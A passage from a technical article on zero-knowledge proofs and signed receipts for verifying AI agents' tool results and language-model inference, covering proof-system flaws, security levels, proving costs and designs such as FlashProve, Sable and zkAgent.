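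Making a proof zero-knowledge need not add much computation. According to Thaler, the masking polynomials in systems based on sum-check can usually be very small compared with the statement being proved. The larger risk is that a buyer assumes a "ZK" product hides the data when it doesn't. A company with confidential data should therefore ask the supplier whether the proofs are zero-knowledge.

### Proving that an output satisfies a rule

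Sometimes a verifier needs to know only that a result obeys a rule, not how the agent arrived at it. Gabbay proposes "certificates of validity" for such cases. Before acting, an agent attaches a short proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy, and the receiving system rejects any action without a valid proof. The proof covers only compliance with the rule, so the agent can use a language model of any size to choose the action.

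Suppose an agent may pay a refund if the amount is at most 1,000 or a manager has approved it. Gabbay translates such rules into expressions that equal 0 when the rule holds and are positive when it fails. The statement "s = t" becomes (s − t)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A range check, such as "at most 1,000", gives 0 if it passes and 1 if it fails, so a refund of 1,470 gives 1. This is multiplied by (k − 1)², where k is 1 if a manager has approved the refund and 0 otherwise. With approval, the product is 0 and the payment may go ahead. Without approval, the product is 1 and the system refuses.

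Addition works for "and" because squares of whole numbers are never negative and so cannot cancel out, but in a finite field, nonzero squares can add up to zero. With p = 5, for example, 1² + 2² = 5 = 0, so two failures would look like a success. Gabbay therefore suggests proof systems that can handle whole numbers, such as Zinc, and says that a practical version would encode the rules differently.

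A rule can also require the steps that support a result. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table of powers contains the correct entry 2² = 4 but fails the check because it lacks the entry 2¹ = 2, from which 2² = 4 should be derived. A company could require each payment to come with the approval it depends on, and a zero-knowledge proof could keep the approving manager's name private.

The certificate identifies the policy and the action, and contains the public data, the proof, and the key and settings needed to check it. It therefore records which version of the policy the agent had to satisfy, which would help an auditor if the company later changed its limit.

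This approach saves the most work when a result is hard to find but easy to check. An agent might search for hours for a delivery route that visits 40 customers in under 200 kilometres, but the proof only has to cover the 40 visits and the total distance. Checking the refund total against the rule "y is the sum of the March rows" requires the same additions as the original program, so it saves no work. A looser rule, such as "the total is between 0 and 5,000", would take less work to prove, but 4,210 also satisfies it.

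Gabbay's June 2026 paper describes the implementation as ongoing and leaves benchmarks to future work, so nobody yet knows how large the savings are. The company also has to write the right rule. An agent could satisfy the refund policy above and still pay the same customer twice, because the policy doesn't forbid it.

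## How a valid proof can accompany a wrong result

If a proof system is sound, nobody can feasibly prove a false statement. But a true statement may still mislead the manager, for example if it concerns a different table or program from the one the manager has in mind. Mistakes in the proof system's equations or code can also make false statements provable.

### A false table

Suppose the hosting firm adds a made-up refund of 90 to the database one afternoon in March. Nobody checks the rows before the firm commits to them, and it publishes the commitment C that evening as usual. The March rows under C now add up to 4,210, so the firm can prove that total without breaking any cryptography.

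A better proof system wouldn't help. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a design for proving which language model produced a reply, and lists the truth of outside tools' outputs among the things the design does not protect. The program could require the bank's signature on every row, which would exclude the made-up refund, but the firm could still leave out real refunds.

### A correct run of the wrong program

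Now suppose the table is accurate and has a fifth March row, a refund of 90 that the company cancelled before paying. The manager wants to know the total paid out, which is 4,120. A program that doesn't read the status column returns 4,210, and even an honest firm would prove this total and believe it.

The verifier identifies the program by a short value derived from its code, such as a hash. The auditor can't tell from this value how the program treats cancelled refunds, so they have to get the source code, compile it, check that the compiled program gives the same value, and read how the code treats each status.

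Bugs in a program can allow a valid proof to accompany a false result. Google's Quantum AI group published a zero-knowledge proof about a highly efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys. Two weeks later, in April 2026, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a proof with better figures on every measure. The firm got these figures by exploiting memory-safety and logic bugs in Google's Rust code, not by making an advance in quantum computing. Anyone who compared only the two proofs would have preferred the bogus one. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

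The auditor also has to consider the libraries the program uses. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, zkSecurity reports that its AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for programs that run on the zkVM OpenVM. A dishonest prover could make a program that used the library accept any false "pairing equality", a relation between points on elliptic curves that some programs check. OpenVM's proving system was not at fault, and programs that didn't use the library were unaffected.

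### A proof for another request

A proof that refunds in March 2025 came to 4,210 stays valid when someone attaches it to a question about March 2026. The verifier's software therefore has to compare the query, program, commitment and output in the proof with the ones it expects, and check that the commitment is recent enough. As with receipts, a fresh nonce in the statement prevents reuse. In Song's design, the client supplies one.

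An application might try to prevent reuse by recording every proof it has accepted. This can fail because some proofs are malleable, meaning an outsider who sees a valid proof can turn it into a different valid one. The altered proof would not match any on record.

Ambiguous encoding can also make a valid proof pass for the wrong request. For example, the refund tool might accept an optional list of shops, where a missing list means all shops and an empty list means none. If both requests have the same encoding, a proof for one also passes for the other. Song's encoding records each field's type and length, and distinguishes a missing value from an empty one.

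A proof may also cover less of the answer than the user assumes. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving that a particular language model produced a reply, does not establish that the reply is complete. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival design, points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply.

### Equations that leave a value unconstrained

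The refund circuit picks out March rows with two equations, where mᵢ is the month, kᵢ the flag and eᵢ a helper value that the prover supplies:

kᵢ = 1 − (mᵢ − 3) · eᵢ

(mᵢ − 3) · kᵢ = 0

Suppose the developer forgets the second equation. For an April row, mᵢ − 3 is 1, so the first equation becomes kᵢ = 1 − eᵢ. An honest prover sets eᵢ to 1, which makes the flag 0 and leaves the row out, but a dishonest prover can set eᵢ to 0, which makes the flag 1. An April refund of 90 then counts towards March, and the proof for 4,210 passes. The developer's tests would probably not reveal the mistake, because they use the honest prover, which always supplies the right helper value.

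Missing constraints of this kind are the most common flaw on record. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK software from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 124 broke soundness and three broke zero-knowledge. Of the 141, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those, about two thirds of the collection, had too few constraints. The largest group, 34 flaws, came from mistakes in translating ordinary program logic into equations. In another 25, the circuit did not restrict its inputs properly. Most of the reports came from security audits, so the proportions partly reflect what auditors look for.

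With a zkVM, the developer doesn't have to do this work, but a mistake in the zkVM's own equations affects every program that runs on it. L2BEAT, a site that tracks blockchain projects, lists three serious flaws that RISC Zero disclosed in 2025. The first, in June, was a missing constraint that affected every instruction using three registers. These include ordinary addition, so a prover might have been able to falsify even the refund total. The security firm Cantina observes that when such a constraint is missing, a valid proof no longer shows that the program ran correctly. The second flaw, disclosed in August, was an error in signed division, and the third, disclosed in October, could be exploited by a malicious host.

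Numbers can also wrap around when they exceed the prime p. Solberg's system uses a p of about 2.13 billion because provers work faster with small numbers. At that size, a refund total counted in cents would wrap at about 21.3 million. A circuit therefore needs range checks that keep both sides of every equation below p. Solberg proves that Sable's equations never wrap and that each building block allows only one output.

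### Flaws in the proof system and the verifier

The software that checks a proof's equations may be wrong even when the equations are correct. In a non-interactive proof, the challenges come from a hash, which has to cover every value the prover could otherwise adjust afterwards. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six systems, Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64, left out such values. A prover could therefore fit a false claim to challenges it already knew. Each fix needed one or two lines of code. Four of the teams fixed the flaw within a week of the report, while Ceno's took about four months.

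OtterSec gives several reasons why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to the programmer. In software with several layers, each team may assume that another layer hashes the value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to leave out values that seem safe to omit.

A sound system can become unsafe when someone installs it wrongly. The 2024 survey reported no known, publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system, but attackers exploited the crypto project FoomCash in early 2026. Rekt's *Default Settings* traces the attack to a misconfigured Groth16 verifier.

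Other projects escaped such losses, partly because outside researchers reported the flaws first:

- LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* describes a bug in the zkVM SP1 that made false statements provable. According to Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*, SP1's developer patched it before any funds were at risk, but critics wanted more public disclosure.
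- Scroll, which operates a ZK-rollup, made an emergency upgrade on 23 February 2026 after a researcher reported a flaw in its prover software. It published the patch only afterwards.
- The cryptography company Axiom forged proofs that the unmodified verifiers of stwo-cairo, StarkWare's proof system, accepted. It reported the flaw on 5 June 2026. No users lost assets, because the blockchain Starknet accepts proofs only from authorised provers.

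Authorisation worked for Starknet because it stopped outsiders from submitting proofs. It would help the auditor less, because the authorised prover would be the hosting firm she wants to check.

A more fundamental problem is that the security argument for the Fiat–Shamir transformation itself assumes a perfectly random hash function. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that failed with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) demonstrated a failure in a standard protocol that people use. It showed how to turn any program into another that gives the same results but allows a prover to prove a false output. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) draws the wider lesson that an idealised security argument can make people trust an insecure scheme.

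This attack requires a specially built program, so no one can use it to forge a total for an arbitrary refund query. But if the hosting firm supplies the program, the auditor can't rule out the attack by running the program on test data, because a rigged program would return the right totals. She is safer if she writes the program herself or has someone independent write it.

### Security levels based on conjectures

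Hash-based proofs, including STARKs, have had a different theoretical setback. The prover commits to long lists of values that should fit a polynomial of limited degree, and the verifier tests this at random positions. Testing more positions gives more security but makes the proof longer. To decide how many to test, many designers relied on conjectures that each position adds more security than mathematicians could prove.

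In a common setup, the list has twice as many entries as the polynomial has coefficients. Each tested position then adds about one bit of security under the optimistic conjecture, but only about half a bit under the proven analysis. A proof that tests 128 positions therefore has 128 bits of security under the conjecture, but only about 64 under the proven analysis.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several of these conjectures, which concerned the widely used tests FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. A month later, *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) identified further weaknesses in systems with small fields. It also notes that several deployed systems use the optimistic settings.

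The disproofs matter less to an auditor with a refund proof than to the many commentators who, Mohnblatt (2025) reports in *Proximity Gaps*, called them a huge blow to SNARKs. A false conjecture doesn't by itself let anyone forge a total, and the proven security level of 64 bits still holds. But the supplier can no longer justify advertising 128 bits, and the real level may be anywhere between the two. Sixty-four bits would be too few to protect a valuable claim against a forger working offline.

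The remedy is to test more positions. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the foundation behind the Ethereum blockchain now wants 128 bits of provable security and no longer accepts levels that depend on a conjecture. Solberg already uses proven bounds for Sable and reports a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for its interactive proof. Of those 103 bits, 30 come from a hashing puzzle that adds computation to every forgery attempt. When buying a proof system, the auditor should ask which part of the advertised security is proven.

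### The gap between real numbers and field arithmetic

Averages, exchange rates and neural networks require rounding, unlike a refund total in whole cents. Finite fields have no ordinary fractions, so a circuit usually represents a decimal as a scaled whole number, such as 91 hundredths for 0.91. Small rounding errors can then make a false statement provable.

Suppose a company rule limits March refunds to 3,750 euros. The refunds total 4,120 before conversion, and the exchange rate is 0.9137, so the correct total is 4,120 × 0.9137 = 3,764.44 euros, which breaks the rule. A circuit that keeps only two decimals of the rate computes 4,120 × 0.91 = 3,749.20 euros and accepts the total. The proof is valid for the circuit's arithmetic, even though the refunds exceed the limit.

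*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in earlier zero-knowledge protocols for certifying neural networks. Such a protocol may prove, for instance, that a network treats similar people alike. The underlying analysis assumes real numbers, but the proof uses rounded numbers in a finite field, which lose even more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic. A network could therefore receive a certificate for a property it lacks.

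Azkaban, the system they published in September, uses interval analysis, which replaces each uncertain number with a range that is sure to contain it. In the refund example, the rate lies between 0.91 and 0.92, so the total lies between 3,749.20 and 3,790.40 euros. Part of this range is above the limit, so the total fails the check. A total within the limit can also fail, but one above it can't pass. Azkaban does this analysis inside the proof, with special procedures for division and for the sums of products that neural networks use. On fairness certificates, it was up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier protocol. It can also certify that small changes to an input won't change a network's decision, which Das and colleagues believe no earlier zero-knowledge system could do.

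Language models pose another difficulty because they normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg notes that a model's results can vary with the hardware routine and with how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one word, which can then change the rest of the reply.

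Sable therefore proves the output of an integer version of the model. In a test on Wikipedia text, this version agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Results were much closer on whole tasks, with integer versions of two other models scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests. If the company used such a model to sort refunds by reason, the proof would show how the integer version sorted them, but the original might have sorted some differently.

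Song avoids this substitution by checking samples of the original floating-point computation, allowing for rounding. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each category and still pass. So neither design proves that the provider ran all of the original model's computation exactly as expected.

### What formal verification covers

Developers can rule out many of these flaws by writing their claims as theorems and having a proof assistant, such as Lean, check every step of the proofs. For the March rows, the theorem would be that the two equations force the flag to be 1 when the month is 3 and 0 otherwise. Without the second equation, the theorem is false, so the proof assistant would reject any attempted proof. The theorem covers every value of the month and the helper, while testing can cover only some.

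These two equations follow a standard pattern called IsZero, which zkSecurity used as a test case to compare verification tools for circuits. Some of those tools also target the zkVMs SP1 and Jolt.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents formal verification as a reason to trust FlashProve. According to Solberg, the Lean proofs cover the soundness, completeness and zero-knowledge of the whole protocol, but Anthropic only tested the C++ and CUDA programs that carry it out.

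A protocol can be provably sound when its hash covers every necessary value, while a program implementing it leaves one out, which is the mistake OtterSec found. For an auditor, errors in the verifier matter most, because that program accepts or rejects proofs. A bug in the prover may cause an honest proof to fail or expose private data, but a correct verifier would still reject a false total. Developers with limited time should therefore verify the circuit and the verifier before the much larger prover. Song's Lean work for FlashProve-Next includes executable verifiers alongside proofs about the protocol.

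Someone also has to check that the theorem expresses the intended requirement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a formal proof covers only its own model and specification. If the specification is to add every March row, Lean can confirm that the program meets it even though the total includes the cancelled refund of 90.

AI has made formal proofs much easier to write, so more of the work is now choosing and reading the specification. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes how the company Succinct used Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to existing proof systems. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for peer review. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests on AI-written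 Lean code before relying on it, and mentions that Lean had a soundness bug.

### How receipts fail by comparison

The code for a receipt is much simpler. It canonicalises a record, hashes it and calls a standard signature library. Mistakes still happen, as with Acta's contradictory signing instructions and XAIP's shortened hashes. Bad canonicalisation usually causes the auditor to reject an honest receipt, which she will notice and can investigate, whereas a missing constraint causes her to accept a false proof that looks the same as a true one.

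Stolen keys are the greater danger for receipts. A thief with the hosting firm's key can sign a receipt for 4,210, but cannot sign for any other firm, and the hosting firm can revoke the key. A soundness flaw in a popular zkVM affects every firm that uses it, and a dishonest firm can exploit it without stealing a key. However, a firm can use its own key to sign a false total at any time, but can prove one only if it finds a flaw.

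The firm can sign the computation proof as part of the receipt. An outsider would then need both a flaw and the firm's key to forge a total in its name. If the firm itself cheats, the signature at least shows who supplied the false proof. The receipt should also record the versions of the proof system and the program. When a developer discloses a flaw, the auditor can then find the affected proofs and, if the firm has kept the original rows, ask for new ones from the repaired version.

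## What proofs cost for databases, code and language models

Making a Sello receipt takes about half a millisecond, whether the tool added up four refunds or searched a million documents. A computation proof takes longer to make when the tool does more work, because each step of the program adds equations. Proving the four-row refund total takes almost no time, but proving a long reply from a large language model can occupy a graphics processor (GPU) for minutes.

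The hosting firm pays to generate the proof, and the auditor has to download and verify it. The most useful figure for the firm is the ratio of proving time to the tool's running time without a proof, because the firm can use it to estimate how much extra hardware it would have to rent.

### Database queries and ordinary programs

If the refund table had a million rows instead of four, an ordinary processor would add them up in about a millisecond. The computation needed to prove the total would depend on how the firm committed to the table, and on whether it used a purpose-built circuit or a zkVM, which can prove runs of ordinary programs.

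Measurements of Sable, Solberg's proof system, allow a rough estimate for each case. Sable proves runs of language models, but it too spends its time committing to numbers and checking equations between them. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU, it took 398 seconds to prove a run with about 600 billion committed numbers, or about 1.5 billion a second. The refund circuit adds the flag, the helper value and the running total to each row, so a million rows need three million numbers, which would take about two milliseconds at that rate. Fixed overhead, such as moving data to the GPU, would take longer than the proof's arithmetic.

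This assumes that the firm's nightly commitment is a polynomial commitment, which a proof can use directly. If the firm published a Merkle root instead, the proof would also have to cover the hashing of the whole table. With rows of up to 64 bytes, that takes about two million hashing steps, one for each row and one for each inner node of the tree. Solberg built a circuit for the hash function BLAKE3 and proved its equations in 2.8 microseconds per step. At that rate, two million steps would take 5.6 seconds, not counting the commitments.

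A zkVM also has to record every processor instruction in the trace. If each instruction adds 50 to 100 numbers, a plausible range, a GPU working at Sable's rate would prove 15 to 30 million instructions a second. An ordinary processor core executes about three billion a second, so proving a program on the GPU would take 100 to 200 times as long as running it on the core. Selecting and adding the March rows needs perhaps 20 million instructions, or about a second of proving. Hashing is the larger problem, because one BLAKE3 step takes over a thousand instructions in ordinary code. zkVM developers therefore often supply a separate hashing circuit that programs can call.

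| Proof of a total over a million rows | Main work | Estimated proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built circuit, polynomial commitment | 3 million numbers | Milliseconds, plus fixed costs |
| Purpose-built circuit, Merkle root | 2 million hashing steps | About 6 seconds |
| zkVM with a hashing circuit, Merkle root | The same hashing and 20 million instructions | About 7 seconds |
| zkVM with hashing in ordinary code, Merkle root | Over 2 billion instructions | One to three minutes |

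These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A real query would also need range checks, and sorting or joining tables would add more work. Even so, the estimates suggest that a firm expecting to prove many queries should choose a commitment its proof system can use directly. Proof of SQL and PoneglyphDB are built specifically for SQL, the standard database language, so developers don't have to write the equations for each query by hand.

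Verification is a smaller burden. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zkVM to prove that an agent runs the program its owner registered, and reports that verification takes milliseconds. In the paper's general description of a zkVM, the setup fixes a maximum number of steps. The firm can predict the length of a refund query, so the limit is not a problem there. But an agent may also ask a tool to run code the agent has just written, and nobody knows in advance how long that code will run. The firm would then have to set a generous limit or split long runs into several proofs.

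### Document retrieval

Agents often need documents as well as totals. For example, an agent handling a complaint might search for the company's refund policy on damaged goods. A typical retrieval tool represents each document by a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. The client can't see the database or the index, so a dishonest host could leave out a document or run a less thorough search to save computation.

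Comparing the question with every vector would be slow. HNSW, a common index, links each vector to some of its neighbours, so a search can move from one vector to another that is closer to the question while keeping a queue of the best candidates. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof for this search. The host commits to the vectors and the index, and the proof shows that the results follow from running the agreed search on both. Proving time grows with the number of search steps, and the proof doesn't have to process vectors the search never reached.

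Proving a typical query on a test database of a million vectors with 128 numbers each took 50 seconds on a single processor thread. Jiang and colleagues report that this is over a thousand times faster than earlier methods. An ordinary HNSW search of that size takes about a millisecond, so the proof takes roughly 50,000 times as long. An agent that makes ten searches would need more than eight minutes of processor time for the proofs, although several threads could share the work.

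HNSW is also approximate and can miss the closest document. If it does, the proof of the incomplete result is still valid, because the host ran the agreed search correctly. The proof doesn't cover the earlier step of turning the question into a vector. A neural network usually does this, so proving that step involves the same kind of computational overhead as proving a language model.

### The first proofs for language models

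Some tools are language models. The company might use one to sort customers' refund requests by reason, and want proof that the hosting firm ran the large model it charges for. A model computes its output from its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model with 32 billion weights does roughly 32 billion multiplications per token.

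Proofs are feasible at this scale because the sum-check protocol can prove the product of two large tables of numbers without committing to each individual multiplication. In Solberg's 16,384-token test with such a model, the prover committed to about 37 million numbers per token, or about one for every 900 multiplications. The run also needed 700 billion lookups, which check that a value appears in a table of permitted values. The proof uses these lookups for rounding and other operations that are awkward to write as equations.

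The first systems were much slower. According to Solberg, zkLLM (2024) took under 15 minutes to prove an inference by models with up to 13 billion weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved an inference by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. They report speedups of 279 and 185 times over two earlier systems. However, Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial proof of concept for a single token, and a useful reply may contain hundreds. They describe zkLLM as covering only particular components of a model.

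DeepProve, the system by Gailly and colleagues, covers all the tokens of a reply. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google, so a 200-token reply from Gemma 3 would take more than two minutes to prove. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the proving rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute and reduced the memory each machine needed, but the firm has to pay for all the machines.

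### Large models on a single GPU

In the second half of 2026, three systems reached models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, each on one GPU.

The company Attestable reported generating proofs for Google's Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. In its technical post, the company calls the benchmarks "alpha results" and limits the text to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can normally handle. A proof for a text of that length would take about five minutes at the reported speed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares this post with the company's less cautious launch announcement, which declared the technical obstacle solved.

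Attestable did not name its proof system or publish a security analysis, so outsiders can't check its claim of 100 bits of security. As of 12 August, nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmarks either. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than measurements that come with public code.

Anthropic released FlashProve and its code in November. It proves runs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. It also needs 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, from which it feeds the weights to the GPU in pieces. The test used a version of the model with weights compressed to four bits each.

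Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only previous proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when it proves many requests together, which is more than 5,000 times faster.

Before proving anything, the provider has to commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. The commitment hides the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, after which the provider has to make a new commitment. Spread over that many requests, the 39 minutes adds very little time to each.

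Sable generates proofs for several models with public weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token request, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents of GPU time. That is about $16 per million tokens. Sable's proofs are far larger than the other two systems', and they are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would leak a provider's private weights. Sable therefore suits an auditor who can download hundreds of megabytes and is checking a model whose weights are public.

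| | Attestable | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick, 4-bit | Qwen2.5-32B |
| GPU | One H100 | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Text in the test | One sequence of 16,000 tokens | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One sequence of 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | 53 tokens a second | 111 tokens a second | 41 tokens a second |
| Proof size | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 18.78 MB per request | 106 to 477 MiB across all tests |
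| Verification | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds on a CPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
| Proving time compared with plain execution | Not published | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |

Attestable and Sable are the closest comparison in the table because their models are about the same size. On a single long text, Attestable's reported speed is about 30% higher than Sable's. On four texts of about 4,000 tokens each, Attestable reported 77 tokens a second, compared with 65 for Sable. However, they used different GPUs and different models.

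### What a speed in tokens per second leaves out

FlashProve proves 111 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the rate for a single request as 17.41 tokens a second. One request of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about a minute to prove, while a batch of 24 takes about three minutes and 40 seconds. Batching saves a busy provider money, but each customer waits longer for a proof. A batch of 64 raised the rate only to 123.31 tokens a second and was unreliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

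Longer sequences also take more time per token. Sable took 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384, the same total number of tokens. Attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on all earlier ones, requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence length. At 16,384 tokens, it accounts for about half of Sable's work. FlashProve avoids most of this computation because it is limited to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a short question and answer, but an agent's instructions and tool descriptions could fill it before the manager asks anything.

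Solberg also notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that follows the text in the 1,024-token window. The rate of 111 tokens a second refers to tokens the prover processes. Under the default policy, a batch yields only 24 checked tokens in about 220 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than matching the model's top choice. Sable checks every token of the reply. It also checks the random choices that models make to vary their wording, which FlashProve doesn't check.

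Each ratio depends on what the proof system's designers count as plain execution. For Sable, Solberg timed the integer version of the model on purpose-written software. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100s, and adjusted for the number of GPUs. The ratio was about 72 across runs and 94 under the heaviest load. Song describes the baseline more narrowly as prefill, the stage in which a model processes a finished text all at once. Generating a reply one token at a time normally takes more GPU time per token, so using generation as the baseline would give a lower ratio.

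A provider that proved every request would need about 72 to 94 GPUs for each one that serves customers. Even proving a random 1% of requests would add between 72% and 94% to its GPU bill.

Some published ratios are wrong. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper that noze examined, puts the overhead of proving a small neural network at about 1,000 times. The timings just before that claim are 0.008 seconds for the plain run and 0.6 seconds for the proof, a ratio of 75.

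noze also warns against measuring progress by comparing systems on different hardware. A 2025 preprint reports 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on one processor core. Set against Attestable's 53 tokens a second, this looks like an 8,000-fold improvement. But an H100 does far more arithmetic per second than one core, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from better proof methods.

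Integer arithmetic also changes some of a model's output, an effect not reflected in the speeds. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Sable's integer model differed more often on a similar test. A provider could serve the integer version to everyone so that the model it serves is the one it proves, but customers would then get that version's answers.

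### Proving only a sample

Song's design, FlashProve-Next, is meant to reduce the work of proving a run by proving only randomly chosen parts of it. The provider commits to a record of the whole run before drawing the samples.

The number of samples depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch. If half the computation is wrong, each sample has an even chance of missing the error, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider working offline can try again with a new commitment whenever the samples expose an error. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves a chance of at most 2⁻⁴¹ that any of them succeeds. The design takes 105 samples from each of three kinds of work, so a proof needs 315.

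Catching smaller amounts of cheating takes more computation. To detect a provider that gets 10% of the work wrong, the proof needs 2,073 samples, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long. If an outsider supplies the randomness after the provider has committed, the provider can't retry as freely. In that case, Song accepts a weaker guarantee with 153 samples.

A proof with 153 samples for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time on an Nvidia RTX 6000D. The proof was 8 MiB. Sable proved a complete 4,096-token run of a model more than fifty times as large in about a fifth of that time, so sampling has not yet made proofs faster to generate in practice. Sampling may do better on large models and long replies, where it skips more of the work. Its clearer advantage today is that the provider can serve the original model unchanged. Song has not yet proved that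 this faster version of the system is zero-knowledge.

### Proving a whole agent run

Showing both where the refund tool's result came from and which model read it requires proofs for both the tool and the model. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The paper considers a provider that runs both the model and some of the tools on its own servers. Such a provider could substitute a cheaper model or invent a tool result to steer the agent without the user seeing it, even if the rest of the agent ran on the user's own device.

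zkAgent starts from the finished transcript. In the refund example, this contains the manager's question, the model's request for the March total, the tool's result of 4,120 and the model's answer. While writing, the model had to work one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The prover already has the whole text, so it can run the model over all of it in a single pass.

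This works because the model's causal mask prevents any position in the text from using later positions. The prediction after "refunds in March came to" is therefore the same whether or not the rest of the sentence is there. One pass gives a prediction at every position, and the proof checks that each token the model supposedly wrote agrees with the prediction for its place. The proof covers every step from the text to the chosen token, including those that turn tokens into numbers and back.

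If each of 512 tokens needed a separate proof covering all the text up to that token, the proofs would together cover 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions. A single pass covers 512 positions, about 256 times fewer.

The model didn't write the tool's tokens, so zkAgent links each tool result to a separate, smaller proof. If the tool is a known program, a zkVM proof shows that running it gave this result. If the result came from a website, a zkTLS proof made from a notarised web session shows that the site sent it. The final proof requires the text in the transcript to match the result in the smaller proof.

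Whether zkAgent would catch the faulty refund tool depends on the kind of proof used. With a zkVM proof that the correct program ran on the committed rows, the provider could not pass off 4,210 as the total. With a zkTLS proof, 4,210 would pass if the database's website had sent it. Neither kind guarantees that the model reports the result correctly, so the company would still need a report checker.

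Rounding can also prevent an honest provider from producing a proof. Some systems choose how to round based on the input, and an unusual input may produce numbers that the equations can't handle. Wang and colleagues set the rounding from the model's weights alone, and their scheme guarantees that an honest provider can always produce a proof.

Proving a 512-token GPT-2 transcript took 0.40 seconds per token, about three and a half minutes in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. In a second test on a real run of a coding assistant, the complete proof took 99.74 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to verify.

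zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token, and Wang and colleagues report that it is 767 times faster than zkGPT. DeepProve is slightly faster than zkAgent, at about 0.34 seconds per token for GPT-2, yet Gailly and colleagues claim only a 20- to 60-fold improvement over earlier work. The two teams evidently compared their systems with earlier ones under different conditions. The zkAgent figures imply that zkGPT needs about 307 seconds per token, although Qu and colleagues reported less than 25 seconds for an inference. A longer text is the most likely explanation, but the hardware may also have differed.

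GPT-2 is far too weak for the work companies now give to agents, so Sable's figures are a better guide to the cost of proving a useful agent's run. At the same GPU price, proving a 16,384-token run of Qwen2.5-32B would cost about 28 cents. That excludes any proofs for the tools, and the proof would not hide the weights. Proving the total of a million refunds with a purpose-built circuit would cost less than a cent. If the company distrusts only the refund tool, it can save nearly all of the expense by having the hosting firm prove only the total.

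## Notarised web sessions, trusted hardware and re-execution

A signed receipt from the refund tool's server and a computation proof both require the hosting firm to install new software, and few services that agents call offer either. The company can get useful evidence in other ways, most of which take far less computation than proving every call. A notarised web session doesn't even require the hosting firm's cooperation.

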